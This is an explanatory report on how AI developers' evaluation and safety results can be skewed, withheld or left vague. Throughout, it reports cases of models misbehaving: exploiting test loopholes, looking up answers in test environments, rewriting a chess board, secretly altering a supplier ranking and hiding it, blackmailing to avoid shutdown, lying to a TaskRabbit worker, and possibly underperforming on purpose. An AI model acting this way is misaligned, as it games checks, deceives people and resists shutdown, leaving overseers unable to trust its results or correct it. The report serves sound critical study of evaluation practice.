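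Senior insiders rarely make such admissions, but LeCun was not a close witness. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements to start a company based on a different approach to AI. The public record confirms his account for Chatbot Arena, but he spoke of several benchmarks without saying which ones or how much the scores changed. He also didn't say that Meta trained on test questions, so his account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

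Reporting scores from different variants of a model on different benchmarks can mislead readers even if every variant is on sale. Suppose one variant scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another scores 60% in mathematics and 80% in conversation. A table with only the best score in each subject would suggest that customers can buy a model that scores 80% in both, although neither variant does.

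### Choosing the scaffold and the provider

Some tests measure the scaffold almost as much as the model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve them, a model has to open files, run commands and edit code, which it can do only through the tools its scaffold provides. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15.

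Prompt wording made much less difference on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. One model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and settings, but the test has only 198 questions, and repeat runs with identical settings varied just as much. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on this test matched those from independent runs, which is evidence against widespread inflation, at least on a simple test that anyone can repeat.

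A model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Developers of open models let anyone download them, but most testers rent access from a provider that runs the model on its own computers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites an Epoch AI chart in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short, returned nothing or refused requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do, so the rule accounts for part of the gap. The providers' failures were bugs and mostly lowered scores, but a developer could still benefit from them by testing a rival's model through a bad provider.

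A developer can also adjust the scaffold, run the benchmark, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat. After enough rounds, the scaffold fits the benchmark's tasks, and the score overstates how well the model will handle new ones. This is the same selection effect as with many variants, except that the developer is choosing among setups.

Looking for a better setup after a bad result can be legitimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official scaffold discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that condensed long conversations, and the score tripled. The original score probably understated the model's ability, but OpenAI examined the setup because the score was low.

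### Choosing attempts, tasks and scoring rules

The number of attempts allowed per task can decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, A wins by 60% to 50%. With five attempts and full credit for any success, A still scores 60%, but B scores 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Either rule may suit some purpose, but a developer that has seen both results can choose the rule that makes its model win.

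Leaving out tasks usually has a smaller effect. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* attributes this to infrastructure challenges and reports that Epoch AI itself uses the 484 problems that work on its own equipment. A model that solves 350 of the 500 problems scores 70%. If the 23 missing problems are all ones it fails, leaving them out raises its score to 350/477, or 73.4%. If they are of average difficulty, the score stays near 70%. There is no sign that OpenAI chose which problems to omit based on results, but an evaluator who drops "broken" tasks after seeing which ones the model failed could gain those 3.4 points.

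Looser marking rules can raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, at first rejected some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers because of their phrasing. When it began to accept answers such as "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's overall index, while Maverick rose by one point. The correction was reasonable because Scout's rejected answers had been right. But a developer that ran its own tests could apply the looser rule only to its own model.

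These choices also multiply, so three scaffolds, two rules on attempts and two marking rules make 12 possible scores for one model, and readers normally see only one. A developer that pre-registers its choice can't pick from the 12 afterwards.

A score can be inflated by mistake, as may well have happened with IQuest-Coder. This fairly small model beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, and The Decoder reports that it attracted a lot of attention in its first days. Then an outside developer discovered that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including later changes that fixed the bugs, and the model had looked up the answers there.

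### Comparing the model with disadvantaged rivals

A developer can improve its position in a table without changing its own score. In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched models within a few days and published tables comparing them with competitors. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced where the numbers came from. The four new models had close scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, ranging from 67.4% to 75.4%, but the companies had not run a common experiment. Google and Meta said in their notes on method that many of the rival scores came from public rankings or from the rivals themselves, and OpenAI's table repeated whole groups of figures from Anthropic's.

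Marie worries that a developer may give its new model the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, then compare its score with an older one that a rival's model got with less effort. He does not object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match.

Companies can report very different scores for the same model on a benchmark with the same name. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 19.6% and Meta 46.7%. Meta's higher scores for its rivals' models are the opposite of what a deliberate handicap would produce. On OSWorld 2.0, however, Meta reported a lower score for Opus 5 than Anthropic did, 68.3% against 75.4%. The discrepancies probably come from different versions, tools or time limits, and they don't show bad faith. But anyone who compares one company's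 score from its own table with a competitor's score from another table could misjudge the gap by more than 20 points.

The obvious solution is to test every model in the same way. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives every model the same basic scaffold, with a command line and no special tools. But a uniform scaffold may underrate a model that works best with its developer's own software. Epoch AI advises using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to measure the limit of what AI can do.

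A developer can also avoid comparison with competitors by reporting scores on an internal benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a new internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its previous model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain what the benchmark contained. He found similar internal tests in announcements by Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Outsiders can't check such scores. He wants developers to publish an audit trail with every score, including those from internal benchmarks, showing how they reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how they guarded against leaked answers.

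### When a favourable choice becomes misleading

Every evaluation involves choices, and some will favour the developer by accident. A favourable choice is misleading if it would change a reader's conclusion and the developer doesn't disclose it where the reader is likely to notice. This is true even if the developer broke no law on false performance claims and didn't mean to deceive.

By this standard, Meta's launch announcement was misleading even though it contained the words "experimental chat version", because few readers would have guessed from them that the high-scoring version was not the one they could download. A developer that tests ten variants and publishes the best score should say that it tested ten. Running only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems for technical reasons is acceptable if the developer says so and doesn't compare the result with a rival's score on all 500.

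The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, found a much larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

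ARC Prize explained that the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its own developer's tools. It published both scores with labels, along with the cost of each run and the results at all six reasoning settings. Readers can therefore see that the six runs ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so choosing the best one made little difference.

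Other people then dropped the labels. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

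METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had an even wider range of results for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol exploited loopholes in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its scaffold, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World reports that the time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out. The last estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving the attempts out meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

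METR normally counts such attempts as failures, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. Instead, it published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Readers would have placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, if they had seen only the lowest figure, and would have credited it with tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks if they had seen only the highest.

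## How can a model be made to look safer or more dangerous than it is?

A model that fails to break into a test network may still be able to do so, because the testers may not have done enough to draw out the ability. A developer can therefore get a reassuring score on a dangerous capability by ending that work early. Exaggerating the danger is harder in such a test, since a model that breaks in has shown that it can, than in tests of how a model tends to behave, where researchers can try many scenarios and publicise the most alarming transcript.

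### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack on 5% of its attempts. If testers run it ten times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that every attempt fails, and the developer can then truthfully report that the model never succeeded in testing. If they run it fifty times, that chance falls to about 8%.

Testers can also calculate which success rates remain plausible after a run of failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. Zero successes in 20 attempts is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. Low rates matter when attackers can easily retry. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

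All this assumes that testers use the model as skilfully as an attacker would. If they don't, extra attempts won't help much, because a thousand failures without a debugger reveal little about what the model could do with one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw when testing OpenAI's o1 were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Suppose a model scores 40% and 70% of its failures are spurious. Turning all of those into successes would raise the score to 82%, and turning half of them would raise it to 61%. Either correction would move the model from below a 50% warning level to above it.

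### Low effort, high bars and shifting rules

Weak elicitation has produced some large underestimates. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes several. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research when it allowed one attempt per task, and at about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Stein-Perlman also reports that other researchers used better elicitation to raise Meta's result on a set of cyber tests from 5% to 100%. He doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta could not have known that from its own tests.

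None of these cases shows that anyone limited elicitation on purpose, and good elicitation is expensive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on specially prepared data, only on older and less capable models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. A developer could also train a model to underperform on chosen tests.

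Another method is to compare the model with unusually able people. Suppose a model answers 55% of a set of virology questions correctly, typical virologists answer 45%, and a hand-picked team with a week to prepare answers 75%. The developer can describe the model as better than experts or far worse, depending on the baseline. There seems to be no documented case of a developer choosing a baseline for this purpose. The nearest is Stein-Perlman's complaint that Anthropic set two biology thresholds absurdly high, one for an experiment on how much a model helps people and one for questions about bioweapons. A reader of his article defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require the long-term memory or continuous learning that real projects do. That is a reasonable argument for discounting a high score, but a developer that relies on it should say so before it sees the results.

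There is better evidence of developers changing their evaluation standards between models. After testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic said in its Claude 4 report only that its models were below the threshold, and did not mention its earlier verdict. Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks but gave them one.

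A follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), adds that Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before the company had to meet it. The new version excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The follow-up presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old version. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The standard concerns theft of the model, so the change did not affect any test score.

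### Results from before and after safeguards

A developer can make a knowledgeable model look ignorant by testing it with its safeguards on. Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions but refuses 90% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, it will score about 7.5%. This score fairly measures what the model tells an ordinary user, but it greatly understates what someone could learn after getting around the refusals. If the developer instead publishes only results from tests with the safeguards off, readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

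Developers have sometimes reported only results from models without safeguards (pre-mitigation) or only results from models with them (post-mitigation). Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what the main developers had published. Google gave only post-mitigation results for the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 1.5, even though customers could easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on any data they liked. Anthropic gave only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, from a "low-refusal" version whose refusal rate it didn't state. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. OpenAI did best, reporting both kinds of result for o1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get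 access to versions without them.

Bowen and colleagues could not get pre-mitigation models either, so they estimated dangerous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind an attacker might make. A safety filter classed 39 of the rewritten questions as unsafe. The researchers put those 39 to four models, and another AI system judged whether each model complied.

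| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on multiple-choice chemistry questions, but GPT-4o was at least three times as likely to comply with harmful requests. If a score of 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release, while o1 may be safe to offer online as long as nobody steals or retrains it. If the limit is 80%, all four models pass. A developer that reported only pre-mitigation results could then declare GPT-4o safe without revealing that its safeguards failed half the time. The developer might then use the same safeguards in a more capable successor.

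The experiment used only 39 requests, so GPT-4o's true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%, although even the low end is well above the other models' measured rates. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which might have affected how it responded to them. Someone who can answer multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons can't necessarily make one. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, Bowen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and stress that they did not conduct a formal safety evaluation.

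One objection to the proposal by Bowen and colleagues is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses to use them. They reply that both results help people plan for later models and for the failure of safeguards. Their reply is stronger because a developer can rarely be sure from failed attempts that an ability is absent. Another objection is that a version without refusals is itself dangerous if someone steals it. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict security. That seems right, since a developer that never builds such a version will not know what the model could do without its safeguards.

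### Did OpenAI test the right version of o1?

On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. In the original *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), the company warned that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly", but did not say which versions it had tested. Readers noticed that o1 scored worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on some tests. When Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He said he wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better.

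Mowshowitz objected that the tests were supposed to establish whether o1 was dangerous before its release, but OpenAI had run them on a weaker model. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

On 19 December OpenAI added an explanation to the online version of the card. It said it had run its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, which outside testers had also used, and its own safety evaluations, such as tests of refusals, on the released version. Mowshowitz had therefore overstated his case, because he thought the refusal results also came from an earlier version. He had also wrongly presumed that METR tested the final version. But OpenAI had already launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card did not cover.

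OpenAI defended its decision by saying that both versions had the same base model and that the later training had only improved how well o1 followed instructions and formatted its answers. According to NBC Los Angeles, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC in May 2025 that such minor changes would not have significantly improved the model's intelligence or reasoning. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

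The defence is plausible but incomplete. A model that ignores a required format can fail a task it would otherwise solve, so better instruction-following can raise its score on a dangerous skill. Roon himself said the released o1 was much better at programming than o1-preview. But OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy and "medium" for persuasion and weapons-related risks, and under its policy at the time, only a "high" rating would have blocked release. Nobody has shown that the final version would have reached that level. The low scores also made o1 look bad to customers, which suggests carelessness more than intent. Rerunning a few of the most relevant tests would have settled the question.

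OpenAI was clearer the next month. In the *o3-mini System Card* (2025), it named the versions and said it had tested the final model on everything except red teaming (attempts to provoke misbehaviour) and two persuasion tests with human participants. A former technical employee called testing intermediate versions bad practice in a Financial Times report described by The Decoder, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The same worry applies to safeguards, as with GPT-5.5, whose final ones were not tested.

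### Do developers explain why their results imply safety?

A developer that tests the right version thoroughly still needs to explain how the scores support its conclusion. Stein-Perlman's main criticism in 2025 was that developers seldom did this. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model, which came close to the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought they could not already do so. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Stein-Perlman did accept that DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous.

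Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. This argument had a logical gap because, as Stein-Perlman observed, a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He wanted developers to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, addresses similar issues.

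Three months later, Stein-Perlman found that developers had changed their argument. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and relied on safeguards instead. This answered part of his criticism, because a developer that assumes its model is dangerous has to show that its safeguards work rather than that the model lacks those capabilities. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence about their safeguards against misuse, while DeepMind had published almost none.

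Some model reports in 2026 came closer to what he wanted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's cyber abilities, and readers can compare them with the Critical threshold the company had set in advance, even if they disagree with that threshold. But OpenAI was explaining why a model was dangerous, which is easier than showing that one is safe.

Anthropic has relied on comparisons between models to assess new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it based its overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This inference is sound if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the tests cover the skills that matter.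 Any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 would also affect the conclusion about Sonnet 5.

Tests also stop being informative as models improve. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with one experimental scaffold on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the autonomy threshold then rested mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company and on qualitative impressions. Anthropic disclosed this and described the model as in a "gray zone". A company might set aside a test after its model exceeds the threshold because it wants a favourable verdict, or because it has learned that the test was too easy. Judgments from staff who use a model every day may be more accurate than results from a saturated benchmark, but those staff work for the company that wants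 to sell the model.

### Do researchers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think exaggeration is the bigger problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. Supporters of the ape research celebrated a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not count how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented his own chimpanzee's interactions with its trainers and found that they had been prompting it without realising.

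Selectively published transcripts can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, researchers who run a scenario 200 times have an 87% chance of getting at least one alarming transcript. Readers who see only that transcript learn that the behaviour can occur, but almost nothing about how often it does.

In one of the best-known examples, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had with the lie.

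Missing controls can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In some experiments, researchers told a model to complete a task and also to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model is inconsistent just as often, the shutdown result may reflect confusion over conflicting instructions. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as hacks, since a model might just be playing badly. But they accept the study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

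The most public dispute concerned an Anthropic experiment from May 2025. Researchers gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) recounts that the result made headlines and came up in Congress, usually without mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. They closed off other options until the harmful one looked best. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, explained that if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, they added a line saying he was on a plane.

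David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said such results came from a flawed method designed to attract headlines. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind accused most papers on scheming of interpreting "cherry-picked results". José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, objected to researchers who try a prompt, get a striking answer and announce a discovery. He wanted to know how likely the behaviour was and what caused it. Sacks belonged to an administration that opposed much AI regulation and Krier works for a developer, but Orallo has no such obvious stake.

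Safety researchers have motives to exaggerate too. Summerfield and colleagues think sincere concern can lead people to over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, especially in a small community whose members share the same expectations. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about showing policymakers "scary demos" to get more funding. He considered this a valid tactic if they kept it separate from scientific measurement.

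The researchers who ran the blackmail study were open about what they had done. Lynch said he wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", and noted that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had made it very clear that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Sören Mindermann, a co-author, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research replied that the institute's criticisms did not apply to every study. Summerfield and colleagues agree that they do not, and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. Sacks used the Summerfield paper to support a broader dismissal than it had made.

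Both sides can be right because they are often discussing different questions. The blackmail experiment is good evidence that a model will choose blackmail under some conditions, but poor evidence of how often it would do so at work. Researchers can help readers see which question a test addresses by publishing their prompts. In the o1 system card, OpenAI printed a prompt from Apollo Research, an organisation that designs tests for scheming, both with and without pressure to achieve the goal "at all cost". OpenAI explained that the stronger version mainly tested whether the model could scheme. Heavy prompting does not explain all of the deception Apollo found, however. In a separate scenario without such pressure, the model secretly rewrote a ranking of suppliers to favour its assigned environmental goal, then concealed this when questioned.

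Some of the evidence now comes from outside invented scenarios. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had set out to provoke those incidents, so they are harder to dismiss as contrived.

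## How are results withheld, delayed or left vague?

Developers and evaluators can also influence a decision by leaving people without the result they need. Someone who looks for evidence about a model's safety may run into four different gaps:

- Untested: nobody ran the test.
- Unpublished: someone ran the test but kept the result private.
- Late: the result came out after the decision it could have informed.
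- Vague: the result came out in time, but without the detail that readers need to judge it.

An unpublished result only needs to be released, but if the model was never tested, someone has to run the test first. A late result may be accurate and complete, but it can't help a customer who has already signed a contract. A vague result is the hardest problem to notice because it looks complete. None of these gaps proves bad faith. A developer may skip a test because it is expensive, or publish late because its staff are still checking the figures.

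### Why an untested model looks like an unpublished result

When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the model for safety, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But anyone could download the weights, so DeepSeek could not have recalled the model if someone had later found a serious problem.

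DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) distinguishes describing a policy from publishing a result that readers can match to a particular model. A company could truthfully make the same general statement whether a given model had passed a thorough test, failed one, or been skipped while other models were tested.

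Most of the evidence of what a developer knew about its model before release is inside the company, in test logs, internal messages and computing bills. Outsiders can test the model after release, but their results show only how it behaves.

Even when no result is public, people can sometimes infer from the law that a model was assessed. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, explains that since 2023 China has required security assessments and official registration for public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot open to the Chinese public has therefore probably gone through some kind of assessment. But China's system is closely tied to control of information, so the assessment may reveal little about whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

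### How many models come with safety results?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured how much safety evidence Chinese developers publish. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had results at or before launch, and the other 22 had results only after launch.

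SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted a result only if it concerned a named model and gave a number or a substantive finding, for example on harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. It did not count general claims that a developer had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information that did not meet its definition.

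The percentages look especially low because SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would score 10%, while a company that released a single model with results would score 100%, although both published results for their most capable model. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count versions differently.

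The review also can't show how many models the companies tested beyond the 31 with results, so the share tested could be anywhere from 3.6% to 100%. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This finding doesn't depend on how many small versions a company releases. The standard is demanding, since a developer that published tests for only two of the three would fail it, but it applies to the models for which such tests matter most.

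SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, which suggests that the American share would be higher but below 100%. A fair comparison would also need to count every American variant. For example, the improved o1 that OpenAI launched in December 2024 would count as a model without results because the o1 system card did not cover that version.

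The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares Chinese and American companies directly, but covers much more than safety tests. It scores each company on 100 indicators, including where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use its models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 for those scored in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

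The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies have changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four came in below the average. But companies scored in both years also lost points, with OpenAI down 14, Meta down 29 and the French developer Mistral down 37. In some cases, a company had stopped disclosing information it had disclosed before.

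Companies did comparatively well at reporting that they had evaluated their models, but many did not describe their methods well enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let third-party evaluators test models before release, and none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Among the leading American developers, vague results are probably a more common problem than a complete lack of results.

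### What do detailed model reports leave out?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks but not experiments in which people attempt a task with a model's help. It measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

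The first version has 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, how the model did, how people did on the same questions, and what the developer concluded. Several criteria concern the types of distortion described earlier. For example, a developer should name the exact version it tested, list the safeguards that were on, and say how many times it ran the test. It should also say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

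Three of STREAM's creators then applied it to reports that developers had published before it existed, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers assessed each criterion separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

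| Model report | Date of report | Criteria at least partly met | Example of a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | How an easier answer format affected a virology score |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | A sample question from a private test on bioweapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Human experts' scores |

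OpenAI's o3 report left out details that could have changed a reader's conclusion. OpenAI used a multiple-choice virology test on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the new model appeared to be no better. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models were already close to the highest score they could get. OpenAI stated which format it used, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the o3 report. But it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference.

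Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published research and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because they had answered the harder version of the virology test. Even so, readers who learned that the model was about as good as an expert, or better, would see the risk very differently from readers who learned only that it was better than the last Gemini. DeepMind could have included the comparison with experts without revealing any secrets.

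Anthropic described one of its private tests as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or plan a difficult procedure. One sample question, with the name of the pathogen removed, would have helped.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met by any. Among other things, no report gave a sample question, fully described elicitation or said concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most for spotting manipulation, because a developer that never says what would count as a dangerous result can call almost any result reassuring. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not say how it would reach an overall conclusion if results were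 above some thresholds and below others.

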